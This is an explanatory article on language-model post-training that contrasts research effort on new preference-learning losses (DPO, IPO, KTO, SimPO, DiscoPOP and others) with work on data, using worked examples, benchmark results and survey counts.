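# New Loss Functions or Better Data: How Post-Training Research Divides Its Effort

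## What is the difference between working on the loss and working on the data?

Post-training is all the training a language model gets after pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions, reasons through problems and behaves as its developers want. Researchers can try to improve post-training by changing the loss function or the data. The loss function (the loss, for short) is the formula that training minimises, and it determines how each example changes the model's weights. The data is the set of examples.

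Since 2023, researchers have published dozens of new losses for post-training, but some in the field doubt that the effort has gone to the right place. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, considers the choice among DPO-style losses (explained below) far less important than the starting model and the data. Judging that claim requires some knowledge of how post-training works and what working on the loss or the data involves.

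### From text predictor to assistant

A pretrained model continues text, whether or not the continuation answers a question. In an example from Lambert, the prompt is "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona and fragments of what looks like an encyclopaedia's calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, names Bush, adds the dates of his two terms and stops.

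A lot of later work starts from the recipe that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. The first step was supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which hired labellers wrote good answers to prompts and the model learned to reproduce them. SFT is the simplest kind of post-training, and it changes only the data; the loss is still the one used in pretraining, which penalises the model for giving a low probability to the next word of the text.

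Writing good answers is slow, and people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better. So the second stage collects preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Ouyang and colleagues had a labeller rank four to nine answers to the same prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. They used these pairs to train a reward model, a language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, the reward, for any prompt and answer.

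The reward model's loss uses a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In this formula, every answer y has a hidden score r(y), and a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which converts any number z to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%, and if A's score is higher by 2, it is about 88%. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the pairs, so the loss falls as the chosen answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

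### The RLHF objective and PPO

In the third stage the assistant itself trains against the reward model. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and its objective is:

maximise: average of r(y) − β · KL(p, p_ref)

The average is over prompts and the model's own answers. For a given prompt, p(y) is the probability that the model assigns to answer y, and p_ref(y) is the probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT. The KL divergence measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over the model's own answers, and it is zero only when the two models agree completely. The number β sets how strongly the loss penalises this divergence. The penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on, and without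 the penalty an optimiser will find strange answers that score well.

Since a written answer consists of discrete words, nobody can differentiate this objective directly, and Ouyang and colleagues turned to reinforcement learning. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, had tested on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO runs in a loop:

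1. The current model writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each answer, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. Another network, the value model, estimates the score that one should have expected. The difference between the actual and the expected score decides whether the words of the answer become more or less likely.
4. The weights move in small steps, several times over the same batch, and the loop starts again with fresh answers.

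PPO's distinguishing feature is a clip in the fourth step. Once a word's probability has moved by more than a set fraction, such as 20%, in the direction the score favours, the objective stops rewarding further movement. This helps prevent one lucky batch from damaging the model.

The recipe became famous because labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. But it is laborious. It requires a reward model, a value model and a reference model besides the model it is meant to produce, and training has to pause repeatedly while that model generates answers.

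### How DPO does without a reward model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way round most of this. Their method, DPO, starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution. For any reward r, the best possible model is:

p(y) = p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The optimal model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward, then divided by Z so that the probabilities add up to one. Z is the sum of p_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers. To prove that this is the optimum, we can rewrite the objective as β · log Z minus β times the KL divergence between the model and this distribution. The first term does not depend on the model, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the objective is highest when the model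 matches this distribution. A smaller β makes differences in reward change the probabilities more. If answer A has a reward 0.2 higher than answer B, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds of A over B by e², or about 7, while a β of 1 multiplies them by about 1.2.

As it stands the solution is useless, because nobody can add up Z over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

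r(y) = β · log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) + β · log Z

So one can read a reward off the model's own probabilities, apart from the troublesome last term. The Bradley–Terry formula, however, uses only the difference between two rewards. Z depends on the prompt and is the same for both answers, so it drops out in the subtraction. What remains is the probability of a human preference, written without any reward model. Fitting it to the pairs by the usual method of maximum likelihood gives the DPO loss:

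loss = −log σ( β · ( log(p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/p_ref(rejected)) ) )

In *Lecture 6* of the course that accompanies the textbook, Lambert shows that the core of this method takes four lines of code. The model generates no text during training. Methods that train on preference pairs through a single loss in this way are called direct alignment algorithms, and they now include many variants of DPO.

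### What data work consists of

These formulas don't determine where the pairs come from. People have to make them, starting with the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers who had tried early InstructGPT models in OpenAI's web interface. They dropped prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, and they accepted at most 200 from any one user so that a few users couldn't fill the dataset. For the very first models, labellers had to write the prompts themselves, because people seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3.

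The team must then decide which models write the answers. Ouyang and colleagues mostly used their own model after SFT. A team can also use answers from the model it is training (on-policy data) or from quite different models. Lambert describes an approach used for the open model Olmo 3 that relies on a gap in quality between the two answers. The chosen answer might come from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion.

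For the next step, labelling, OpenAI used a screening test to hire about 40 contractors and gave them written instructions. One important decision was what the contractors should prioritise. They were to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, even if a request might be harmful, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. Many teams now have another language model do the labelling, and they must decide how to ask for its judgement. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which a model had scored each answer both overall and on separate aspects. The same two answers can swap places as chosen and rejected depending on whether researchers use the overall score or the average of the aspect scores.

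Filtering removes unsuitable examples from the data. Ouyang and colleagues removed training prompts that contained personal information and told labellers to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear. Skipping unclear prompts has a drawback, since real users do write them.

The last part of working on the data is mixing datasets. For one of their reward models, Ivison and colleagues combined UltraFeedback with four other general datasets and added a sixth, PRM800k, to cover mathematics. The versions they used ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 examples, so anyone who mixes them must also decide how much of each to use.

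Some work changes both the loss and the data. When Ouyang and colleagues noticed that PPO had made their model worse at some standard language tasks, they added a term to the objective that rewards the model for predicting pretraining text well. This changed the loss and also added pretraining text to the training data. Switching between PPO and DPO changes the data as well as the algorithm, because PPO trains on answers the model has just written, while DPO learns from a fixed dataset.

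### One pair, two losses

Arithmetic on a single preference pair shows what changing the loss and changing the data can each affect. Suppose the prompt asks who was president of the United States in 2006, the chosen answer names Bush, and the rejected answer names Clinton. Let h be the chosen answer's log-ratio to the reference, log(p(chosen)/p_ref(chosen)), minus the same quantity for the rejected answer. At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so h is 0. Later in training, the chosen answer's log-ratio might be 1 and the rejected answer's −2, so h = 3. The odds of Bush over Clinton are then about 20 (e³) times the odds under the reference model.

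With β = 0.1, the DPO loss for this pair is −log σ(0.3), about 0.55. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proposed a variant called Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which sets a target of 1/(2β) for h and squares the distance from it. Here the target is 5 and the loss is (3 − 5)², or 4. As *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out, IPO sets the same target margin over the reference model for every pair.

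The numbers 0.55 and 4 are on different scales, so comparing them directly means little. The weight updates depend on the slope, which is how fast the loss would fall if h changed.

| Value of h | DPO loss | DPO push on h | IPO loss | IPO push on h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.043 upwards | 4 | 4 upwards |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.038 upwards | 0 | none |
| 8 | 0.37 | 0.031 upwards | 9 | 6 downwards |
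| −3 | 0.85 | 0.057 upwards | 64 | 16 upwards |

At h = 3 both losses push h up, IPO about 94 times as hard as DPO. A different learning rate can make up for much of a constant factor like that, but it is harder to imitate how the push changes with h. DPO still pushes h up at 5 and at 8, more and more weakly but without ever stopping, whereas IPO stops at 5 and pushes h back down above it. A researcher who works on the loss is choosing how the push changes with h.

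Suppose the labeller clicked on the wrong answer. Clinton then counts as chosen, and the same model has h = −3. Both losses still push h upwards, which now means towards Clinton. DPO pushes a third harder than it did with the correct label, and IPO pushes four times as hard. Nothing in either formula could reveal the mistake. Some variants assume that a certain share of labels is wrong and weaken every push to allow for it, but they don't identify which pairs are mislabelled. Only a person or program that checks the data can correct the label.

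Reversed labels are common. OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so for roughly one pair in four a second labeller would have made the opposite choice. Much of that disagreement must come from differences in taste, but it enters the loss in the same form as an error. Experiments are needed to measure how large either effect is in practice, because a single pair cannot show it. Real datasets hold many thousands of pairs, in which mistakes partly cancel and correct labels outweigh wrong ones, and a loss with a very different formula may produce much the same model.

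### Why a published gain is hard to attribute

The right experiment is an ablation, which changes one component and holds the others fixed. Schulman and colleagues ran one in the paper that introduced PPO. They trained simulated robots on seven tasks, with three runs per task, and scaled the scores so that random behaviour got 0 and the best result on each task got 1. Removing the clip without replacing it lowered the average score from 0.82 to −0.39, mostly because of a very low score on one task. The clip, or something that does the same job, clearly matters.

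The same experiment also shows how such comparisons can mislead. The width of the clip is a hyperparameter, a setting chosen before training, like the learning rate or β. Widths of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 scored 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70, while the best version with a KL penalty instead of a clip scored 0.74. A researcher who had tried only the width of 0.3 would have wrongly concluded that the penalty was better.

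In language models, tuning can determine whether a method appears to work at all. The DPO paper came out in May 2023, but by Lambert's account no clearly influential model used the method until that autumn, after people had found suitable data and an unusually low learning rate. The formula had not changed. When a new loss beats an old one, readers should therefore ask whether the old one was tuned as thoroughly, since authors have good reason to tune their own method carefully.

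Two training runs that differ only in their seed, the random starting number, produce somewhat different models, and this seed variance can be large enough to matter. Testing adds more noise. The Olmo 3 team tested the same models three times and found a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, against 0.22 on the broader exam MMLU. The difference between two models' GPQA scores then has a standard deviation of about 2 points from testing alone, so a two-point gain from one test of each is weak evidence that one model is better. Lambert advises developers to run several seeds and keep the best model. This makes sense for a team that wants one good model, but it makes a comparison of losses unfair unless every loss gets the same number of tries.

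The data may also have changed without anyone pointing it out. When Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on summarising Reddit posts, both methods started from the same model. With GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time and PPO's 57%. But PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled prompts and its own newly generated answers, while Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned β for DPO. The judge's instructions also affected the results. When GPT-4 compared the two methods directly, it chose DPO's summary in 47% of cases if asked only which was better, and in 54% if also asked to consider conciseness. Human judges chose DPO's in 58%. It is unclear how much of the four-point gap came from the loss, and when Ivison and colleagues compared the two methods on other tasks a year later, PPO did slightly better.

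## Why are there dozens of losses for preference learning?

DPO made it easy to test a different loss. When the method appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to rebuild the RLHF pipeline in the open, and by Lambert's account most openly released assistants had been through only SFT. Rafailov and colleagues had tried DPO only on models with up to 6 billion parameters. Two releases that autumn showed that it also worked on the models people wanted to use, and included everything needed to repeat the training.

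### How Zephyr and Tülu 2 opened the field

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues at Hugging Face (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They first ran SFT on about 200,000 dialogues that GPT-3.5 had written, then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 had scored four answers to each of 64,000 prompts. The answer with the best score became the chosen one and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one, so no human labelled any of the data. A typical run took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors.

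On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers out of 10, Zephyr scored 7.34. Llama 2 Chat 70B, which is ten times the size and which Meta had trained with RLHF on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. GPT-4 had also supplied Zephyr's training labels, which may well have raised Zephyr's score, and Zephyr was still far behind the best commercial models in mathematics and coding.

A month later, *Camels in a Changing Climate* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied Zephyr's preference data and settings to Llama 2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. The largest of the resulting Tülu 2 models trained for about a week. DPO made it better at chat but improved little else. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, rose from 86.6% to 95.1%. Its average over seven tests fell from 73.8 to 72.1, mainly because it got much worse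 at answering questions in languages other than English.

Both teams published their models, data and code, so a researcher with a few processors could download a working recipe, change one line and have a result the same day. Lambert writes that these models "opened the floodgates", and remembers work on DPO methods in 2024 as just as exciting as work on reinforcement learning in 2025.

### A new curve: IPO

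The DPO loss is −log σ(βh), where h is again the chosen answer's log-ratio to the reference model minus the rejected answer's. Researchers can change this formula in only a few ways. They can replace the function −log σ, remove the reference model from h, correct for answer length, require the chosen answer to lead by a minimum margin, or do without pairs. All of these changes have been published, usually to fix a defect in DPO.

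Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues submitted IPO, the squared loss from the earlier worked example, on 18 October 2023:

loss = (h − 1/(2β))²

The DPO loss has a defect that appears when everybody agrees. If people always prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley–Terry formula can match this only with an infinite difference in reward. The best model under the DPO loss then gives B a probability of zero, however large β is, so the pull towards the reference model has no effect. Small samples often produce unanimous labels even when people disagree. If four people in five prefer A, three labellers will all pick A about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and a pair with a single label is always unanimous.

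Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues traced the problem to what the objective rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, RLHF and DPO in effect maximise log(q/(1 − q)), where q is the probability that a person prefers the model's answer to an alternative. On that scale, going from 99% to 99.9% counts as much as going from 50% to 91%. IPO maximises q itself, so going from 50% to 91% counts about 45 times as much as going from 99% to 99.9%. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and people always prefer the first. DPO drives the first answer's probability to 100% for any β. Under IPO, the optimal probability is 62% with β = 1 and 99% with β = 0.1, so β again controls how far the model moves from the reference.

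The IPO paper based its claim that IPO was better than DPO on toy problems with three or four possible answers, and left tests on language models to future work. It also acknowledged that stopping training early can limit DPO's overfitting, and that RLHF with a separate reward model overfits less because the reward model never fits the labels perfectly.

### Ratings instead of pairs: KTO

Ratings of single answers, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, are cheaper and more plentiful than preference pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such ratings. With s for an answer's log-ratio to the reference model, it is:

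loss for a good answer = λ_good · (1 − σ(β(s − z)))

loss for a bad answer = λ_bad · (1 − σ(β(z − s)))

Here z is a rough estimate of the KL divergence between the model and the reference, used as the baseline for judging whether an answer has become more or less likely. If the model makes a good answer more likely only by moving away from the reference everywhere, z rises too and the loss falls little. The weights λ compensate for a shortage of good or bad examples.

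KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than gains. In practice, KTO keeps little of this loss aversion. Its default weights for good and bad answers are equal, and the recommended range gives good answers 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones.

Ethayarajh and colleagues reported that KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. When they started from Zephyr's SFT model and trained on UltraFeedback, replacing DPO with KTO raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 40.0% to 53.5%. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama, KTO still beat DPO after they discarded 90% of the good answers. On the Pythia family of models, they found no significant difference between the two.

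KTO's win on paired data is odd, because the method discards the pairing. One explanation the KTO paper offers is noise in the labels. DPO makes its largest updates on examples where the model disagrees most with the label, whereas KTO's updates shrink toward zero there. This protects the model against wrong labels, but it may never learn from examples that are correct but hard. The paper concludes that no single loss is best everywhere.

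### No reference model: ORPO and SimPO

DPO needs the reference model's probability for every answer, which means holding a second model in memory. Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO), which Hong, Lee and Thorne proposed in 2024, removes it and folds preference training into SFT:

loss = SFT loss on the chosen answer − λ · log σ( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) )

The odds of an answer are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. The first term trains the model to write the chosen answer, and the second trains it to favour that answer over the rejected one. ORPO was appealing because it could combine two stages of training into one. In the KTO experiments, ORPO scored 36.5% on GSM8K, less than the 39.0% of the SFT model it started from. But a rival team ran that test and applied ORPO after SFT, the stage ORPO is meant to make unnecessary.

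Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), by Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), also drops the reference model. It scores an answer by its average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), a(y) = log p(y)/length:

loss = −log σ( β · a(chosen) − β · a(rejected) − γ )

According to *SLIME* (2026), which proposes another new loss, the stated reason for using this average is that it matches the measure used when the model generates text. DPO instead trains a ratio to a reference model that plays no part in generation.

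Without a reference model, dividing by length is hard to avoid, because every extra token lowers an answer's total log-probability. In DPO, the same tokens also lower the reference model's total, so the two answers in each pair start with equal scores. Without the reference, a good answer of 100 tokens at −1 each (a total of −100) would start far behind a worse one of 50 tokens at −1.2 each (a total of −60). Dividing by length gives averages of −1 and −1.2, which put the better answer ahead. The margin γ keeps the push to widen the chosen answer's lead strong for longer, because that push falls to half its maximum when the lead reaches γ instead of at zero.

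SimPO was known for beating DPO while being simpler. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) assume that it outperforms DPO and ask why. But there is some evidence that the reference model, which SimPO drops, is useful. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed it from KTO, the GSM8K score fell from 53.5% to 47.5%. Saving memory doesn't require a new loss either. Lambert notes that computing the reference model's probabilities once, before training, cuts peak memory by about half.

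Smaller changes also got their own names. Conservative DPO (cDPO) assumes that a fixed share of the labels are wrong. DPO with an offset (ODPO) requires a larger margin between the preferred and rejected responses when the preference is stronger, so the dataset must record the strength of each preference. AlphaPO, from 2025, changes the shape of the reward.

### When the chosen answer becomes less likely

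Some of this work responds to a defect that researchers have often seen in real training runs. The DPO loss depends only on h, the lead of the chosen answer over the rejected one. In the earlier example of the president, log-ratios of 1 and −2 gave h = 3. Log-ratios of −2 and −5 give the same h and therefore the same loss, but the correct answer then has only about a seventh of the probability it had before training. The probability taken from both answers goes to other answers that nobody has labelled.

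In likelihood displacement, the chosen answer's probability gradually falls even as its lead over the rejected answer widens. Lambert shows this in a DPO run on a small Olmo model.

Researchers disagree about why training takes this route. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, list several proposed causes, including that the two answers in a pair are often similar and that their probabilities change at different rates. They blame the loss, because once the chosen answer has a large lead, nothing in the formula pushes its probability back up. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) instead points to the model's limited flexibility. A model cannot set each answer's probability independently, so it extrapolates from the labelled pairs to answers outside the data, sometimes wrongly. More than one of these explanations may be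 right.

Not every variant keeps the chosen answer from becoming less likely. IPO keeps the ratio between the two answers' probabilities close to the reference model's ratio, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) pointed out that it doesn't do the same for each answer's own probability. SimPO has the same problem, since lowering both answers' average log-probabilities by the same amount leaves its loss unchanged. ORPO's SFT term does keep the chosen answer's probability up, and several teams have added such a term to DPO. KTO scores each answer separately, so its loss rises when a good answer becomes less likely, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that too high a learning rate will still make good answers less likely.

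Guo and colleagues worry that an added SFT term can work against the purpose of preference training. They rewrite the DPO loss as the sum of two parts. The first raises or lowers each answer's probability according to how often it wins its comparisons. The second keeps the model close to the reference and needs no labels, but in practice DPO computes it only on the labelled pairs. Their method, PRO, adds one "hyper response" to the second part to represent all the unlabelled answers. Its probability is whatever the labelled answers leave over, so any fall in their total probability now affects the loss.

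It is less clear how much harm the defect does, since Zephyr and Tülu 2 used the plain DPO loss and still became better at chat. Researchers nonetheless keep proposing fixes. In February 2026, *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* proposed training several small DPO-style models on separate parts of the data to guard against overconfidence about answers that the data hardly covers.

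### One family of losses

While the number of losses grew, other work showed how closely many of them are related. Lu, Holt and colleagues, in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, use a general form that they credit to Tang and colleagues (2024):

loss = f(βh)

Any function f of one number gives a loss. DPO uses f(x) = log(1 + e^(−x)), which equals −log σ(x). IPO uses (x − 1)², if β is defined as twice its value in the formula above. SLiC, an older method, uses max(0, 1 − x), which has a constant slope until x reaches 1 and zero slope after that.

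This form limits how different the members can be. At the start of training, h is 0 for every pair, so every pair gets the same weight whatever f is. The first update therefore points in the same direction for all these losses and differs only in size, which the learning rate can correct. The losses diverge later, when h differs between pairs and f weights them differently. With β = 0.1, by the time a pair's h reaches 3, its weight has fallen by only 15% under DPO, compared with 60% under IPO and not at all under SLiC. So one would expect DPO and SLiC to give similar models unless training is long, while IPO's could differ more.

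Ethayarajh and colleagues grouped losses differently, defining a family of "human-aware losses" that includes KTO, DPO and PPO's clipped objective, but not SLiC. To test how much the rewards mattered, they ran a simplified PPO on fixed data, with a reward of +1 for every chosen answer and −1 for every rejected one. It did as well as DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, though it was sensitive to its settings. They took this as a sign that a well-shaped loss can make up for crude feedback. This is about the strongest argument in this literature for working on losses.

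Raheja and Pochhi reduce the field to three choices: how rewards relate to preferences, what keeps the model near its starting point, and whether the training data is fixed or newly generated by the model. They also present KTO, SimPO and ORPO as special cases of a single objective, which goes too far because their formula contains both a preference pair and a reference model. KTO needs no pairs, and SimPO and ORPO have no reference model. These three losses differ from DPO in their inputs, which is a bigger change than a new f.

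Raheja and Pochhi wrote their survey to bring order to the losses, but of the three choices, they call the one about data "perhaps the most consequential". A method that learns from a fixed dataset gets no signal about answers the dataset lacks, so it needs examples of everything the model might come to write. A method that generates its own answers can get that missing signal during training.

### Losses written by a language model

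If a new loss is a new f, a program can search for one. Lu and colleagues did this in 2024 with GPT-4:

1. They gave GPT-4 the code of several known losses, with the score each had achieved.
2. GPT-4 proposed a new loss, with a line of reasoning, a name and the code.
3. A program checked that the code ran, and returned any error message for another attempt.
4. The new loss took DPO's place in a public Hugging Face recipe for a version of Zephyr based on Google's Gemma 7B, with all other settings unchanged.
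5. The trained model's MT-Bench score went back to GPT-4, and the loop began again.

After about 100 losses, they tested the best ones on other tasks. They named one of these DiscoPOP, for Discovered Preference Optimization, and presented it as the new state of the art. It mixes the DPO loss with an exponential, and the mixture shifts towards the exponential as h grows. With x = βh and τ = 0.05:

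loss = (1 − σ(x/τ)) · log(1 + e^(−x)) + σ(x/τ) · e^(−x)

The headline gain was on AlpacaEval 2.0, where the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 11.23% with DPO to 13.21%. The wider results are less impressive. The last column below gives the win rates corrected for answer length, with standard errors of 0.6 to 0.7 points.

| Loss | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
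| DPO, trained by Lu and colleagues | 7.888 | 12.81 |
| DPO, Hugging Face's published model | 7.810 | 14.73 |
| SLiC | 7.881 | 13.16 |
| KTO | 7.603 | 13.58 |
| DBAQL, best of the search on MT-Bench | 7.978 | 11.41 |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 14.78 |

The two DPO models were trained with the same recipe and loss, yet their MT-Bench scores differ by 0.078 points, nearly three times DiscoPOP's lead over the first. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the published DPO model is level with DiscoPOP, and the loss that won the search comes last, as one might expect if it had won partly by luck among 100 candidates. DiscoPOP did have a clear lead when GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of the SFT model it started from. Its win rate, again corrected for length, was 65.2%, against 63.3% and 59.9% for the two DPO models. On summarising Reddit posts, DPO was slightly ahead.

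The formula's loss also rises with h at h = 0, where every pair begins, so the first update pushes the model towards the rejected answers. With the β of 0.05 used in the search, the loss rises for any h between about −2.4 and 1.4. Lu and colleagues noticed this and suggested that it might help by adding some randomness to training. But when they trained a model to write positive film reviews with β = 0.01, it got stuck writing mostly negative ones, and they suspected that it was caught in the dip where this rise begins. If a loss that starts out in the wrong direction can score about as well as DPO, these benchmarks probably capture few of the differences between losses.

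## What does the publication record show?

No bibliometric study appears to have tested the claim that post-training research produces more papers on new losses than on better data. Existing studies sort papers by topic, so they group a paper on a new loss for preference learning with one on a new preference dataset.

### Counts by topic

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) sorts alignment papers into four groups by keyword. One group includes any paper on language models that mentions RLHF, DPO, reward modelling, instruction tuning or a few related terms, and by 2025 it made up 82.9% of the total. This group does not separate papers that change DPO's loss function from papers that correct mislabelled preference pairs. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses even broader categories. It counts about 1,296 papers on large language models at five AI conferences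 in 2025, more than on any other topic in any year since 2017.

*Paper Espresso* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 13,388 papers that appeared between May 2023 and April 2026 on Hugging Face's Daily Papers, a feed where users vote for notable preprints and which includes only about 2–3% of new ones. In mid-2024, about a quarter of the papers on reinforcement learning had RLHF as a keyword. By early 2025, about 65% had GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. DPO also became less common as a keyword among papers on language models. So interest moved away from preference learning, but the keywords can't show whether it moved towards data, because a paper on better maths problems for GRPO has the same keyword as a paper that changes GRPO's formula.

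A more useful count is possible. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (2026), a study of bias in peer review, used a language model to sort papers on language processing into seven types of contribution, including "Modeling" and "Data & Benchmarking", based on their titles and abstracts. On 100 papers that people had also labelled, the model's labels matched theirs exactly 82% of the time. The same method should work on post-training papers, although its data category includes benchmarks, which are used to test models, not train them.

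### Counts in surveys of DPO

Two surveys list enough losses and datasets to count by hand. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the literature on DPO up to March 2025. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) covered the same literature in October 2024 and later added work from 2025. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) provides a third list. Published in March 2026, it introduced OXRL, a software framework that implements 51 post-training algorithms, including SFT and PPO. Of these, 20 appear in a table of DPO and its variants.

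The years below are the ones each work gives in its own references or tables.

| What the row counts | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works in the DPO taxonomy of Liu and colleagues | 0 | 4 | over 130 | under 30 |
| Training datasets in the same survey | 1 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Losses in the table of Xiao and colleagues, besides PPO and DPO | 0 | 2 | 14 | 4 |
| Datasets that the same survey describes | 4 | 7 | 13 | 9 |
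| DPO and its variants in the table of Li | 0 | 1 | 19 | 0 |

All three lists put most of the variants in 2024. The peak in the first row is sharper than it looks, because about 70% of the works from 2025 are ICLR papers submitted the previous autumn. A few entries could move by a year without changing the pattern. Xiao and colleagues date IPO to 2023, when the preprint came out, while Li dates it to 2024, when it appeared at a conference. Li also puts AlphaPO in 2024, although it came out in 2025. The drop after 2024 means little, since Liu and colleagues' list stops in March 2025 and Li's table includes only the variants that OXRL implements.

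The surveys differ on whether losses outnumber datasets. Liu and colleagues have 167 works in their taxonomy and 10 training datasets, while Xiao and colleagues tabulate 20 losses and 39 datasets, 33 of which they describe. Neither ratio measures how the field divides its effort. Liu and colleagues set out to catalogue DPO methods, and they list datasets mainly as resources for those methods. Some of their 167 works analyse or compare existing losses rather than propose new ones, and their count of 10 excludes datasets used for both training and testing. Xiao and colleagues describe their table of losses as partial, and at least three of their 39 datasets are benchmarks for reward models.

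Researchers published a great many variants of DPO within about a year and a half, but these lists don't show how many papers on data appeared in the same period.

### New losses on old data

The surveys suggest that many new losses shared a few datasets. Eight of the ten training datasets in Liu and colleagues' survey date from 2023 or earlier, before most of the methods existed. Liu and colleagues also ran their own comparison of DPO variants, training each one on either UltraFeedback or new answers to its prompts.

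The same datasets are still in use. *Topology-Enhanced Alignment for Large Language Models* (July 2026) proposes new losses based on the geometry of a model's internal representations and tests them partly on HH-RLHF, a set of human comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (October 2026) still lists HH-RLHF among the best-known preference datasets and also links to UltraFeedback.

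Neither DPO survey includes citations or downloads in its tables, and both would be hard to interpret as measures of research effort. A paper that uses UltraFeedback to test a new loss will normally cite UltraFeedback, so more work on losses raises the dataset's citation count even if nobody is working on data. Similarly, high download figures for Nvidia's HelpSteer datasets would show that people use them, but not how many people are trying to build better ones.

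Datasets often reuse material from one another. According to Xiao and colleagues, UltraFeedback's prompts came from six existing sources. Nectar, a set of 182,954 prompts with seven ranked answers each, includes prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, among others. MMSafe-PO is HH-RLHF with pictures added, and the Unified Preference Dataset merges eleven earlier sets. A count of 39 datasets therefore greatly overstates the amount of new material, just as a count of 20 losses overstates the number of separate ideas.

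### Papers that count on both sides

Counting papers by topic requires deciding what each one is about, and the surveys show how hard that is. Liu and colleagues put 74 of the 167 works in their survey of DPO research (44%) under "data strategy". That share overstates the amount of research on data, because they sort methods partly by the kind of feedback the methods learn from, so the category includes IPO, KTO and even DPO itself.

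Their treatment of noisy labels is a good example. They discuss eight works on the problem:

- Five change the loss so that wrong labels do less damage. Two of these, ROPO and SPA, also change the data or its labels.
- Two study what noise does to training.
- One, PerpCorrect, finds and corrects the wrong labels and leaves the loss alone.

All eight papers are in the survey's data branch, but only one improves a dataset without changing the loss.

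It is just as easy to mistake a data paper for a loss paper. In the table of losses by Xiao and colleagues, the entry for Step-DPO is the ordinary DPO loss applied to a single step of a mathematical solution. Its novelty is in the data. The method finds the first wrong step in a solution and pairs it with a correct one, and the resulting 10,795 pairs also appear in the survey's table of datasets. The entry for SPIN has the form of the DPO loss too. It uses human answers as the chosen ones, answers from an earlier version of the model as the rejected ones, and that earlier version as the reference. Neither paper is a loss paper if the term means one that changes the formula.

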